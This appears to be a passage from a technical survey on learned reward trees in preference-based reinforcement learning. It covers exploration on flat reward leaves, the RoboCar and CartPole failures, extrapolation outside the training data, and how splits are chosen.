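The agent searches for plans with the cross-entropy method. Each plan consists of 40 numbers, four control settings for each of ten timesteps. For each number, the agent keeps a bell-shaped probability distribution. In each round, it draws 20 candidate plans from these distributions, predicts their total rewards, keeps the best five and moves the distributions halfway toward those five. After ten rounds, it takes the first action of the resulting plan.

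If all 20 predicted flights stay in one leaf, they have equal rewards and the program has no basis for choosing five of them. It keeps whichever five its sorting procedure puts first. The search still narrows, as a calculation from these settings shows. (This is a derivation. Bewley and colleagues did not report measuring it.)

Five random plans vary less around their own average than the distribution they came from, with four-fifths of its variance on average. If the planner moves its variance halfway toward that of the sample in each round, it keeps 90 percent each time, and about 35 percent remains after ten rounds. Over those rounds, the center of each distribution typically moves by 0.57 of the initial standard deviation, in a random direction. The planner ends up with a fairly definite plan that is no better than the ones it rejected, so a narrow final distribution does not show that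 the search succeeded.

A single candidate that enters a better leaf, among the 20, shifts the search only slightly. The program is certain to keep it, but also keeps four arbitrary plans, so the good plan makes up only a fifth of the average. The distributions move halfway toward that average, so their centers move only a tenth of the way toward the good plan. If each candidate has a 1 percent chance of entering a better leaf, the first round contains one that does about 18 percent of the time.

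Bewley and colleagues (2023) point out that the size of this move, which they set at one half, affects how quickly the search narrows. It therefore affects whether the agent repeats what already looks best or tries more varied behavior that people might prefer.

### How long an undirected agent takes to leave

On a plateau, an agent without a model can reach the boundary only by chance. Suppose a leaf is *L* steps wide and closed at one end, where the agent starts. The agent moves one step forward or backward at random, except at the closed end, where it can only move forward.

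The first step forward takes one move. From the next position, the agent has an even chance of falling back and having to repeat that step, so getting one step further takes three moves on average. The step after that takes five, and each later step takes two more than the one before. The total is

1 + 3 + 5 + ... + (2*L* − 1) = *L*².

An agent takes 100 moves on average to leave a leaf that is 10 steps wide, and 10,000 to leave one that is 100 steps wide. Episodes make this worse because each new one puts the agent back at the start. The last column of the table gives the chance of leaving within 200 timesteps, the length of an episode in FoodLava and RoboCar.

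| Width of leaf in steps | Moves if the agent heads straight out | Average moves if it wanders | Chance of getting out within 200 timesteps by wandering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 89% |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 32% |
| 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 1% |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | About one in a trillion |

With a leaf 40 steps wide, the agent needs about 100 episodes, or 20,000 timesteps, to get out once. Without the restarts, it would need 1,600 timesteps.

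Real tasks can be easier than this. An agent that keeps going in one direction for *m* steps before choosing another needs roughly *L*²/*m* moves, so a vehicle with momentum gets out sooner than one that can reverse instantly. Random starting positions help even more. The food in the FoodLava maze covers 4 percent of the area, so if starting positions are spread evenly over the maze, about 16 of the 400 training episodes begin inside the food, and the agent does not have to find the best leaf by wandering. In RoboCar, by contrast, the car starts at the same point every time.

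Cho and Tran say that adding more randomness to the agent's actions is often not enough. They train several exploratory policies on intrinsic rewards, extra rewards that encourage the agent to spread out through its environment, and use what these policies discover about the real reward to improve the main policy. This worked better than the methods they compared it with in both grid-like and continuous tasks with sparse rewards. The exploratory policies must still reach a place where the real reward changes, so wide leaves are harder to escape than narrow ones.

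### Low-reward leaves as barriers

A leaf with a low reward can keep an agent from reaching a better one on the far side. Suppose an agent is in a leaf with a reward of 1 per timestep. The next leaf has a reward of −1 per timestep and takes ten timesteps to cross, and the leaf beyond it has a reward of 2 per timestep. Compared with staying, the agent loses 2 per timestep while crossing, or 20 in total, and then gains 1 per timestep in the far leaf. It therefore earns more in total by crossing if more than 20 timesteps remain after it gets there.

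An agent that moves at random and has just stepped into the barrier has a one-in-11 chance of reaching the far side before it comes back out the way it went in. On average, it spends ten timesteps in the barrier and loses 20 reward. The one trip in 11 that succeeds would have to gain 220 to make up for all 11, which is impossible in an episode of 200 timesteps. Wandering into the barrier therefore lowers the agent's average reward, and a policy gradient method will teach it to stay out. This update is correct for the agent's current behavior, but it takes away the agent's chance of finding the better leaf.

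This is worse than a plateau, where the agent keeps wandering. A value learner with stored experience has a better chance because it can, in principle, learn from one lucky crossing without copying the failed attempts.

The planner's lookahead limits its exploration. It sums rewards over ten timesteps without discounting, so staying in the leaf with reward 1 gives a total of 10. If crossing the barrier takes three timesteps, the total is −3 + 14 = 11 and the planner crosses, but if it takes four, the total is −4 + 12 = 8 and the planner stays. Considering more candidate plans would not change the decision to stay, even when the episode is long enough for a much longer crossing to increase the total reward.

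The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar trap for a drone that provides a communications network. The drone may never learn that temporarily leaving a dense group of users lets it recharge and serve them better later. Before changing the algorithm, the textbook recommends checking whether a random policy ever earns a positive reward, whether a hand-written expert policy can solve the task, and whether the reward arrives later than about 1/(1 − γ) timesteps. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, that is 100 timesteps, or half an episode in RoboCar.

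### The RoboCar failure

Bewley and Lecue reported a failure to which both barriers and a faulty tree seem to have contributed. They trained RoboCar agents on a tree learned from their survey participants' 620 labels. The policies sometimes drove to the goal. At other times they did not head for it and seemed only to keep the car's vertical position on the map close to its starting value of 0.

The first two splits in the tree were sensible. They gave the highest reward for being within 1.16 units of the goal and a smaller positive reward for being within 5.84. The other splits applied only further away. They penalized the car for leaving a corridor between −1.64 and 1.68 in vertical position. Inside the corridor, they rewarded it for facing away from the goal, with a bearing below −2.15 or at least 2.18 radians. (A bearing of 0 means that the car faces the goal directly.)

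Both faults came from causal confusion, in which the tree rewarded something that merely accompanied good behavior in the data. The car always starts facing right, so it reaches goals on the right most easily. Most successful trajectories in the data therefore went straight ahead and rarely left the corridor. The participants preferred these trajectories because they reached the goal, but the tree also rewarded being in the corridor.

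The bearing splits have a less obvious explanation. In many successful trajectories, the car first turned away from the goal to get around an obstacle, while in many failures it drove straight at the goal and got stuck against an obstacle for many timesteps. So at a distance, facing the goal was more common in bad trajectories than in good ones. A split on whether the car was touching an obstacle would have captured the real difference. Bewley and Lecue are not sure why the algorithm did not choose that split, but suggest that participants may not have penalized collisions consistently. They could not explain another bearing split, at −0.676, and attribute it to chance.

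They then counted the timesteps that one of the five agents spent in each leaf over its 1,000 training episodes. By episode 50, the agent had learned to avoid leaves 3 and 8, which had negative rewards. It then explored less and mostly settled in leaves 4 and 7, which had moderate positive rewards. Visits to leaf 1, the goal, rose slowly during the first half of training, peaked around episode 700, and then declined. The agent never fully prioritized the leaf with the highest reward.

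(The paper describes the early effect of avoiding leaves 3 and 8 as a bias toward leaving the corridor. Since the tree penalizes leaving it, a bias toward staying inside makes more sense.)

The thresholds made the goal hard to reach. To drive forward to a distant goal, the car has to face it, which puts it in a region with a lower reward until it is within 5.84 units. A direct route to a goal far off to the side also crosses the penalized area outside the corridor. The car can stay in the moderate leaves without doing either. In episode 975, near the end of training, it spent the whole episode in leaf 6, driving straight ahead although the goal was behind it. That episode still ranked in the top 10 percent by learned reward, as did episode 950, in which the car reached the goal.

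Poor exploration was only part of the failure, because the tree also rewarded the wrong things. Even an agent that explored perfectly would have had a reason to face away from distant goals for a while. Bewley and Lecue did not test whether the agent would have done better if, for example, it had started some episodes near the goal. But their counts show that discovering a better leaf once is not always enough, since the agent found the best leaf repeatedly over hundreds of episodes without learning to reach it consistently.

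### A model-free learner against a planner

Bewley and colleagues made the only direct comparison of learner types on reward trees in the aircraft tasks. They replaced the planner with soft actor-critic, a model-free learner that does not learn to predict how the aircraft moves. On Follow, where the agent has to turn onto another jet's path, the planner did well after 200 episodes. Soft actor-critic needed about 50,000 episodes to match it, which took nine hours, compared with between 25 minutes and an hour for the planner.

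Flat leaves could explain part of this gap, since the planner can look ahead past the edge of a leaf and soft actor-critic cannot. But the planner also started with a model of the aircraft that the researchers had trained on 100,000 random timesteps before reward learning began, equivalent to 5,000 episodes of Follow. Counting those timesteps, soft actor-critic used only about ten times as much experience as the planner.

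The reward also changed during training as new labels came in. The planner could use each new tree immediately because its model of the aircraft was still valid, but soft actor-critic had to revise its value estimates each time. These revisions would slow soft actor-critic down even if the reward had no flat regions.

One result is evidence against plateaus as the main cause. Of the reward models the researchers compared, a tree grown with their original splitting rule seemed to do best in the short soft actor-critic runs and worst in the long ones. If flat leaves were the main obstacle, the trees should have done worst in the short runs, when the agent had explored least. The researchers noticed this pattern on only one task and did not have time to check others. A proper test would train the same model-free agent on a fixed tree and on a fixed sloping reward that ranks trajectories the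 same way.

### Why training usually converged anyway

Bewley and Lecue report that training on tree rewards was stable and convergent in all their experiments, although one might expect agents to get stuck regularly given these calculations. Bewley and colleagues report that in the aircraft tasks, most runs with the planner reached their final performance well within 200 episodes.

RoboCar provides the best evidence that constant rewards do not have to stall an agent. When the labels came from an oracle instead of the survey, agents trained on the resulting tree did as well as the agent trained on the hand-written reward. Only the tree differed from the failure, while the car, starting point and learning algorithm stayed the same. In a later run with oracle labels, the tree rewarded the car both for being close to the goal and for facing it. In such a tree, the reward rises slightly at each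 leaf boundary on the way to the goal.

A staircase also shortens the search. An undirected agent takes 1,600 moves on average to cross a leaf 40 steps wide. If three more splits divide that leaf into four leaves with rising rewards, the agent needs about 100 moves to cross each, or 400 in total, as long as it learns not to go back down. Whether an agent stalls therefore depends more on the order of the leaves than on each one being flat.

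Stable convergence does not prove that an agent has found the best leaf. Bewley and Lecue count the failed RoboCar runs among their convergent cases. Total reward levels off when an agent has learned all it can, but also when it has stopped discovering anything. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the same problem in language-model training, where 70 percent of the steps in its hardest run produced no update.

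Leaf counts can distinguish the two cases. In one FoodLava run with oracle labels, the agent split its time about equally between leaf 2 and the food leaf at episode 100, but spent most of it in the food leaf by around episode 250. In the failed RoboCar run, the counts for the goal leaf were falling by the end, even though the tree still gave that leaf the highest reward.

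## States that no split anticipated

People can label only a limited number of trajectories, and an agent may later reach states unlike any in those trajectories. A reward tree still gives these states a reward, which depends on where the leaf boundaries happen to lie, even if nobody considered such states when comparing trajectories.

### Leaves with no outer edge

The leaves of a reward tree cover the whole feature space, as Bewley and colleagues note, so every combination of feature values belongs to exactly one leaf. This is because each test has only two possible answers, and any number gets one of them, even if it comes from an unfamiliar state.

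In the drone example, leaf A assigns a reward of 1 at any height of 10 meters or more, including 10,000 meters. Leaf C assigns a reward of 3 to any drone below 10 meters with a descent rate below 2 meters per second. That includes a drone climbing at 50 meters per second and one hovering in a pit 30 meters below the landing site.

Someone writing rules by hand could set a threshold at any height, but a learning algorithm normally can't place one beyond the data, because it takes its candidate thresholds from between observed values. Bewley and colleagues use the midpoints between the distinct values that a feature takes in the recorded trajectories. If the two greatest recorded heights are 58 and 60 meters, the highest possible threshold is 59. Every test on height then has the same result at 60 meters and at 6,000, so both heights earn the same reward if the other features are equal. *Stochastic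 Threshold Model Trees* (2020) describes the same effect in ordinary prediction trees, where predictions outside the data stay close to the values of the nearest training samples.

The reward often stops changing at the last split, well inside the range of the data. For example, *Beyond the exoplanet mass-radius relation* (2019) uses a random forest, which averages the predictions of many trees, to predict the size of planets partly from the temperature of their stars. The coolest star in the training data was 2,560 kelvins, but the forest predicted the same size for one planet at every stellar temperature below 4,500 kelvins.

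### How many features a leaf ignores

The aircraft tasks have 30 features, so a region needs 60 limits to be bounded on both sides in every feature. Each test on the path to a leaf adds at most one limit, so a leaf reached by five tests constrains at most five features. The other 25 or more can take any value without changing the reward.

Some of the missing limits make no difference, since a distance can't be negative and the angle between two axes can't exceed 180 degrees. Altitude, speed and g-force have no natural maximum.

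A tree also has one fewer split than it has leaves. The Chase tree that Bewley and colleagues analyze has 17 leaves and therefore 16 splits, so at least 14 of the 30 features have no effect on the reward anywhere.

Splitting every feature once, in every region, would produce 2 to the power 30 cells, or about 1.07 billion. The 200 trajectories from a run of Chase contain 4,000 timesteps, which could fall in at most 4,000 of these cells, or about one in 270,000. Many cells are physically impossible because the features overlap. For instance, the horizontal distance between two aircraft can't exceed the total distance. But even if only one cell in a thousand were possible, more than 99 percent of the possible cells would contain no data.

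Any readable tree therefore has to merge an enormous number of combinations that nobody has examined. This is reasonable for features that don't matter, and the true reward for Chase uses only four features. The risk is that some combinations matter but were absent from the data.

### Dangerous combinations in ordinary leaves

Suppose a car's recorded trips include fast driving on straight roads, and slow driving on straight roads and around corners. Suppose also that people preferred the trips that made faster progress. A tree with a single split at 70 kilometers per hour reproduces their preferences by giving a reward of 3 at or above that speed and 1 below it.

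| Speed | Steering angle | In the data? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 2° | Yes | 1 |
| 20 km/h | 35° | Yes | 1 |
| 110 km/h | 2° | Yes | 3 |
| 110 km/h | 35° | No | 3 |
| 300 km/h | 35° | No | 3 |

Turning the wheel 35 degrees at 110 kilometers per hour would probably make the car skid or roll over, but it earns the same reward as driving straight down a highway. A check of each feature's range would not reveal the problem, because the data include both that speed and that steering angle, but never together.

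A second split could separate sharp steering from gentle steering within the fast leaf. But one side would contain no recorded timesteps, so the split would not improve the tree's agreement with any label, and the algorithm would have no basis for adding it.

Another tree fits the same data equally well, so the labels can't determine which tree is better. The new tree first tests whether the steering angle is at least 10 degrees. If it is, the tree gives 1, and otherwise it tests the speed. This tree gives 1 instead of 3 for a sharp turn at 110 kilometers per hour, because that state shares a leaf with slow turns. An algorithm that favors small trees would choose the tree with a single split, which is the more dangerous of the two.

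The agent may still learn to avoid the sharp turn. If a skid slows the car to below 70 kilometers per hour, the agent loses 2 reward per timestep from then on, which lowers the value of turning sharply. But if the episode ends soon after the skid, the agent loses almost nothing.

### Extrapolation by trees, lines and neural networks

Every reward function gives some value to states outside its data, and a tree's constant value is often safer than the alternatives. Suppose a delivery robot's recorded speeds range from 0 to 3 meters per second, and people preferred the faster trajectories. A linear reward equal to the speed fits these preferences. At 30 meters per second, that reward is 30, ten times the highest in the data, so the robot has a reason to go as fast as its motors allow. A tree with splits at 1 and 2 meters per second might give rewards of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. It still gives 2.5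 at 30 meters per second, so the robot gains nothing by going that fast.

In a task with episodes of fixed length, the method of Bewley and colleagues never gives a flight more total reward than the highest estimated score of any trajectory in the data, however strange the states it visits. The method first estimates a total score for each trajectory from the labels. Each leaf's reward is then an average of the scores per timestep of the trajectories that visited it, weighted by the time each spent there, and an average can't exceed the largest value in it.

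Kalra and Brown set the possible rewards, or their minimum and maximum, in advance, so their trees' rewards are bounded as well. Even the soft output, which changes gradually near the boundaries, levels off far from them. As a state moves away in a straight line, the probability of going left at each test approaches 0 or 1, or stays the same if the state moves parallel to that test's boundary.

Climate researchers value this property for a similar reason. *Model calibration using ESEm v1.0.0* (2021), which describes software for imitating climate models, lists trees' inability to extrapolate as one of their main attractions. It cites a random forest that learned from a climate model's output and automatically conserved water and energy.

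A constant is the wrong extrapolation if conditions keep getting better or worse. In *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019), forests did no better than linear regression at forecasting corn yields from earlier years' data. A forest's predictions can't leave the range of past values, which is a problem if future values do. In Follow, the true reward likewise keeps falling as the distance between the two aircraft grows. But the reward is constant within a tree's outermost leaf, so an agent that is already too far away loses nothing by drifting further.

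How a neural network behaves outside its training data depends on its design. Some networks are built from ReLU units, which give zero below a threshold and rise in a straight line above it. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that, outside the training data, the output of a two-layer ReLU network quickly becomes a straight line in any direction away from the origin, so it can grow without limit.

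Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exactness at Inference* by training small networks to calculate *x*² from examples between −3 and 3. GELU units, common in language models, are a smoothed version of ReLU, and sigmoid units level off at both ends. In the table, the ReLU figure comes from extending the line 6*x* − 9, which Rocha and colleagues give as an approximation, and the tree figure comes from the largest value in the data.

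| Model | Output at *x* = 200 |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 40,000 |
| ReLU network | About 1,190 |
| GELU network | About 1,100 |
| Sigmoid network | Between about 20 and 23 |
| Tree | At most 9 |

The tree makes the largest error in these states, but the direction of an error in a reward function matters more than its size because the agent searches for high rewards. A reward that wrongly keeps rising draws the agent further and further from the data, which a wrongly flat reward does not do.

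*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) finds that as inputs move away from the training data, a neural network's predictions often approach a constant, close to the best prediction possible without seeing the input. According to Rocha and colleagues, this happens mostly in networks with many inputs or with built-in limits on their output. In networks with few inputs and no such limits, the outputs keep growing. This may well include reward networks that take a few physical measurements as input.

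A network whose reward returns to an average can be more conservative than a tree. If a tree's outermost leaf has its highest reward, the most extreme states earn that reward too, whereas the network's reward would fall back toward the average. Rocha and colleagues warn, however, that people are less likely to suspect a plausible constant than a number that is obviously too large. This applies to trees too, because every reward a tree gives is one that some ordinary state also earns.

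### Three gaps in the evidence

A reward can lack support because the tree never tests a feature, because part of a leaf contains no data, or because the whole leaf has data from very few timesteps. Each of these problems needs a different check.

An engineer can easily find untested features by comparing the list of features with the tests in the tree, and can then ask whether each one should matter. Often it shouldn't, but one learned reward for LunarLander ignored speed, which matters for a gentle landing. More data won't necessarily help, because the feature may already vary widely in the recorded trajectories and the algorithm may have ranked other splits higher.

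A region without data is harder to find, because the tree looks the same whether data fill a leaf or leave one end of it nearly empty. The engineer has to compare the leaf with the recorded states inside it. In the Chase tree, the ideal distance to the other jet is 20, but the lowest threshold on that distance is 43.3, so the tests on distance can't separate the ideal distance from a collision. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the labels may have included too few comparisons that would reveal the difference.

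Online training can divide some of these regions, because the algorithm can add a split once the agent has flown somewhere new and that trajectory has labels. This works only while labeling continues and for places the agent visits. An agent that later operates under new conditions gets no such correction.

The third gap is that some leaves contain very few timesteps. In the same Chase tree, the region below the safe altitude of 50 contains only 30 timesteps from four trajectories, or 0.75 percent of the data, and another leaf contains only one. A reward based on so few timesteps can still be right. In 49 comparisons between trajectories that entered the low-altitude region and trajectories that visited the neighboring one, the oracle always preferred those that stayed out of the low-altitude region. When agents later flew 500 times with this tree as their reward, they went too low in only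 eight flights.

*DT-PBO* (2025) offers a way to measure this third kind of uncertainty. Its method learns a tree from pairwise comparisons to find the option a person likes best. Each leaf has a bell-shaped distribution of likely values instead of a single number, and the distribution narrows as informative comparisons accumulate. But the whole leaf shares one distribution, so a state in the middle of the data is assigned the same uncertainty as one far outside it. The calculation also treats the splits as fixed, so it does not account for different trees that might fit just as well, as in the car example.

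Some of the trees that Kalra and Brown trained on Atari games had leaves that no recorded state reached, including two of the four leaves in a Breakout tree and one leaf in a Beam Rider tree. They retrained the trees with a penalty that encourages each test to send states left and right equally often. With the soft output, this improved the agents' average score in Breakout but lowered it in Beam Rider. Spreading the existing data over more leaves adds no evidence about unfamiliar states.

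### The CartPole experiment

Kalra and Brown's CartPole experiment shows how missing data can affect a trained agent. The true reward requires the pole to be nearly upright and the cart to be within 2.4 units of the center of the track. The trajectories, each 20 timesteps long, came from a policy that pushed the cart at random, and an oracle supplied preferences for 2,000 training pairs. Episodes continued after the pole fell because ending them early would have revealed information about the true reward.

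When the pushes are random, the pole usually falls long before the cart leaves the permitted range, so the true reward is already 0 by the time the cart goes too far. The pole's angle alone therefore explains most of the labels. To learn that position also matters, a model would need examples of an upright pole on a cart outside the range, which random pushes rarely produce.

The reward tree had three tests and four leaves, and each leaf could give a reward of 0 or 1. Every test could use both the cart's position and the pole's angle, but most of the learned tree's decisions depended on the angle. The tree gave a reward of 1 for small tilts, and no learned boundary kept the cart within its permitted range. A neural network with two layers of 16 units learned a second reward function from the same labels.

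Kalra and Brown then trained each agent for 500,000 timesteps with PPO, a policy gradient method that limits the size of each update. In the normal setting, the cart started within 0.05 units of the center. In the other setting, it started between 2.35 and 2.45 units from the center, so it was sometimes already outside the permitted range. The scores below are totals of the true reward over 200 timesteps, from ten training runs for each reward and 100 test episodes per run. The interquartile mean leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results.

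| Reward used in training | Normal start: mean | Normal start: interquartile mean | Start near the edge: mean | Start near the edge: interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, hard output | 200.0 | 200.0 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| Tree, soft output | 190.9 | 200.0 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
| Neural network | 156.3 | 179.5 | 20.7 | 8.8 |
| True reward | 200.0 | 200.0 | 172.0 | 185.3 |

From normal starts, agents trained on the tree's hard output got a perfect score. They had learned to balance the pole, which happened to keep the cart within range. When they started near the edge, they still balanced the pole but did not stay within range, because their reward did not encourage it. Agents trained on the true reward did well from the same starting positions, so the task was possible.

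A few unusually good results account for most of the neural network's advantage over the tree near the edge, since its mean there is 20.7 but its interquartile mean is only 8.8. Its lower score from normal starts has a separate cause. Kalra and Brown report that three of the ten agents appeared to suffer from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses a skill it had learned.

The tree's shape was a weakness as well as its data. Each leaf is defined by only two tests, and two straight lines can't enclose an area, so even with perfect labels a tree of this shape would have rewarded some states arbitrarily far outside the permitted range. Rocha and colleagues distinguish two general requirements for correct extrapolation. The model must be able to represent the true rule, and the data must show which rule that is. The CartPole tree met neither requirement. The neural network didn't have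 the same restriction on its shape, but it failed in the same way after learning from the same labels, so the missing data best explains both failures.

The problem was visible in the tree before anyone trained an agent. Kalra and Brown mapped each test's decisions against position and angle, and the missing boundary was obvious. They call the fault a silent misalignment because a perfect score from normal starts would not have revealed it.

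But they already knew that position mattered, because they had written the true reward. Someone who had never thought about the edge of the track might look at the same maps and not notice that anything was missing. The check is also much easier with two features than with 30.

### Recent work on rewards in new settings

Work from 2025 and 2026 finds similar failures in other learned rewards. *RoboScape-R* (2025) compares several rewards for training robots to handle objects. One learned reward became meaningless in scenes it had not been trained on. Hand-written rules remained useful there, as did a reward based on a world model, which had learned how scenes change from a large amount of data. But only the world-model reward produced a policy that succeeded in the new setting. The rules were still valid, but they did not always guide the robot well enough for it to learn to lower its gripper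 and put the object down.

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, reports that current reward models for language models often fail outside their training data because those data are not diverse enough. It also describes experiments in which the models' scores varied much more on unfamiliar material. That extra variation could serve as a warning, but a tree's hard output cannot provide one because it is always one of the rewards assigned to its leaves.

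*Rubric Dropout* (2026) finds that rewards based on written criteria can also fail in new settings. In a medical experiment, the proxy score for quality rose to 72 percent, while a more trusted score peaked at 31.2 percent around training step 240 and then declined.

More varied data helps mainly with the kind of variation it contains. *Divergent Paths* (2026) tests a model that predicts from the record of a language-model agent's actions whether the agent will succeed. For agents built on an unfamiliar language model, the chance that the predictor ranked a successful run above a failed one rose from 0.795 to 0.835 when the training data came from two other models instead of one. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the predictor did no better than an untrained version, however many models the data covered. Similarly, in CartPole, thousands more random trajectories might add very little, while a few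 in which the cart leaves its range with the pole upright would show directly that position matters.

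## Where preference learning places the splits

A learned tree may fail to separate the states that matter even when the recorded trajectories visit all of them. A preference label compares two whole trajectories, so the learning procedure has to infer which timesteps made one better. Bewley and Lecue's method, which Bewley and colleagues later revised, estimates a score for each trajectory, converts the scores into leaf rewards, and adds splits one at a time. Finally, it prunes splits that contribute too little.

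### From labels to trajectory scores

Bewley and Lecue store each label as a number *y*, the probability that the first trajectory is better. Their oracle gives 0.9 if the first trajectory has the higher true reward, 0.1 if the second does, and 0.5 for a tie. The method reads each label as a measurement of the gap between two scores:

*g*ᵢ − *g*ⱼ ≈ Φ⁻¹(*y*)

Here *g* is a trajectory's score, and Φ⁻¹(*y*) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a fraction *y* of the area to its left. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so every clear preference counts as a score gap of 1.28. A label of 1 would imply an infinite gap, so the labels stop at 0.9.

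These measurements usually conflict. Suppose an oracle prefers trajectory P to Q, Q to S, and P to S. The three gaps can't all be 1.28, because the gap between P and S is the sum of the other two. The method picks the scores with the smallest total squared error, which are 0.85 for P, 0 for Q and −0.85 for S.

Bewley and colleagues replaced this step with a logistic formula, in which the probability of preferring trajectory *i* to *j* is 1/(1 + exp(*g*ⱼ − *g*ᵢ)), and chose the scores that make the labels most likely. They found that the change made little difference. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023) explain in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* that the formula removes the need to keep the labels away from 0 and 1, which biases them. Bewley and Lecue had earlier tried the same formula with other fitting algorithms and rejected it because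 most scores came out close to zero while a few were at least thousands of times larger, and one mistaken label could reorder the whole ranking.

Labels determine only the gaps between scores, so adding the same number to every score fits the labels equally well. This is harmless if all episodes have the same length. In Land, however, an episode ends once the aircraft passes the ideal landing position, so positive rewards would give the agent a reason to stay in the air. Bewley and colleagues prevented this by shifting all the scores so that the highest was zero.

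### From scores to leaf rewards

The reward of leaf *l* is

*r*ₗ = Σ (*g*ᵢ / *T*ᵢ) × *n*ᵢₗ ÷ Σ *n*ᵢₗ, with both sums over all trajectories,

where *T*ᵢ is the length of trajectory *i* and *n*ᵢₗ is the number of timesteps it spends in the leaf. In other words, the method divides each trajectory's score equally among its timesteps, then averages these shares over all the timesteps in the leaf.

Equal shares are rarely correct. In a flight that ends with a perfect landing, the timesteps before the landing get as much credit as those during it. Bewley and Lecue chose equal shares as the weakest assumption they could make, because they can't know in advance which timesteps produced a trajectory's score. The errors can cancel out over many trajectories, as long as important and unimportant timesteps appear in different combinations.

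### Two criteria for adding a split

The tree starts as a single leaf. At each step, the program tries every candidate threshold on every feature in every leaf and makes the best split. In the aircraft tasks, 200 flights of 20 timesteps with 30 features give up to about 120,000 candidates for the first split. The search is greedy, so it never checks whether two splits together would achieve something that neither achieves alone.

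Bewley and Lecue choose the split that most reduces the variance of scores within leaves. For each leaf they calculate

*E*ₗ = Σ *n*ᵢₗ × (*g*ᵢ / *T*ᵢ − *r*ₗ)², summed over all trajectories,

and pick the split that lowers the sum of *E* over all leaves the most. This is the criterion of CART, a standard method for growing prediction trees, so they could use fast existing software. The improvement from a split simplifies to

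*n*₁*n*₂ / (*n*₁ + *n*₂) × (*r*₁ − *r*₂)²,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of timesteps on the two sides and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the resulting rewards. If both sides would get the same reward, the split achieves nothing.

Bewley and colleagues added a second criterion, which counts mispredicted preferences. The tree predicts a preference correctly if it gives the preferred trajectory the higher total reward, and a tie counts as an error. The program makes the split that corrects the most predictions and stops growing the tree when no single split corrects any.

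These criteria favor different splits. Suppose two candidate splits each leave 100 timesteps on both sides. The first separates terrible flights from ordinary ones and creates a reward difference of 0.4, while the second separates good flights from slightly better ones and creates a difference of 0.1. The first reduces the variance 16 times as much. But if the tree already ranks the terrible flights last, the first split may correct no labels, while the second may correct dozens. The second split is more useful to an agent that already flies reasonably well.

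Bewley and colleagues also tried a criterion that uses the strength of each predicted preference, but it was much slower and more prone to overfitting (fitting noise in the data).

### A corridor and a goal

Equal credit can keep both criteria from detecting a boundary. In a small example, ten successful trajectories each score 1 and spend eight timesteps in a corridor and two at the goal. Ten failed trajectories each score 0 and spend all ten timesteps elsewhere.

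Each timestep of a success gets a share of 1/10 = 0.1, and each timestep of a failure gets 0. The first split separates the corridor and the goal from everything else. It reduces *E* from 0.5 to zero because all timesteps on the same side now have the same share.

A split between the corridor and the goal would give both sides a reward of 0.1, so the formula above gives it a value of 80 × 20 / 100 × (0.1 − 0.1)² = 0. Counting mispredicted preferences doesn't favor the split either, because the tree already gives every success a total of 1 and every failure a total of 0, so it predicts every label between a success and a failure correctly. An agent trained on this tree earns 0.1 per timestep in the corridor and has no reason to go on to the goal.

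More trajectories of the same two kinds would not change this. Changing it requires some trajectories that enter the corridor and stop there. Suppose each of these spends ten timesteps in the corridor and has a score of 0.

| Loiterers added | Reward in the corridor | Reward at the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.080 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 0.044 | 0.100 |
| 40 | 0.017 | 0.100 |

Two loitering trajectories are enough to justify the split under either criterion. But the corridor's reward always stays positive because every successful trajectory passed through it, even though waiting there achieves nothing.

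Another way to assign credit is to find leaf rewards that add up to each trajectory's score. With loiterers in the data, the successes require 8*c* + 2*m* = 1 and the loiterers require 10*c* = 0, where *c* is the reward in the corridor and *m* the reward at the goal. The solution, *c* = 0 and *m* = 0.5, is correct. Without loiterers, only the first equation remains, and infinitely many pairs of rewards satisfy it. The pair with the smallest sum of squares is about 0.118 for the corridor and 0.029 for the goal, which rewards the agent four times as much for waiting in the corridor as for reaching the goal.

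Bewley and Lecue tried this approach first. It gave extreme rewards to leaves that only very good or very bad trajectories had visited, even for a single timestep, and rewards near zero to many others. It also made every leaf's reward depend on all the others, so they could not use the fast software. They then tried TrueSkill, Microsoft's system for rating individual video game players from team results, with leaves as the players and trajectories as the teams. It gave plausible rewards for a fixed tree, but they had to rerun it from scratch for every candidate split, which took seconds per split.

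The difficulty arises because each comparison covers many timesteps. The tree method in *DT-PBO* compares single options, so it has no credit to divide.

### FoodLava with labels from 62 people

Something similar happened in the FoodLava maze, where the 62 people in Bewley and Lecue's survey each compared ten pairs of recorded trajectories, shown side by side as looping videos. The resulting tree had a leaf with positive reward that covered the upper third of the maze, about eight times the area of the food. Agents trained on it found their way through most of the maze but then got no extra reward for going on to the food.

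Bewley and Lecue suspect causal confusion. Most of the recorded trajectories that reached the upper third also went on to the food, so equal credit gave no evidence that the last part of the journey was necessary. In the example's terms, the upper third was the corridor, and too few trajectories loitered there.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the oracle-labeled offline experiment used the same recorded trajectories and produced a leaf that was only somewhat too tall. The experiments differed in at least two other ways.

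One difference between the oracle experiment and the survey is how pairs were chosen. In the oracle experiment, the program updated the tree after every 60 labels and favored pairs of trajectories whose scores were high or uncertain. This led to more comparisons between good trajectories, which can reveal that some spent longer at the food than others. The survey ran online for a week without updates, and its pairs were chosen almost at random. Bewley and Lecue think updates would probably have improved the result.

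The other difference is how people may have judged successful trajectories. Suppose one trajectory spends eight timesteps in the corridor and two at the goal, and another spends two in the corridor and eight at the goal. If people judge both equally successful and each gets a score of 1, the corridor and the goal both earn 0.1. An oracle that counts timesteps at the goal might instead produce scores of 0.4 and 1.6. The corridor then earns 0.064 and the goal 0.136, so the split is worthwhile even without any loiterers. No experiment has tested how much each of these differences contributed.

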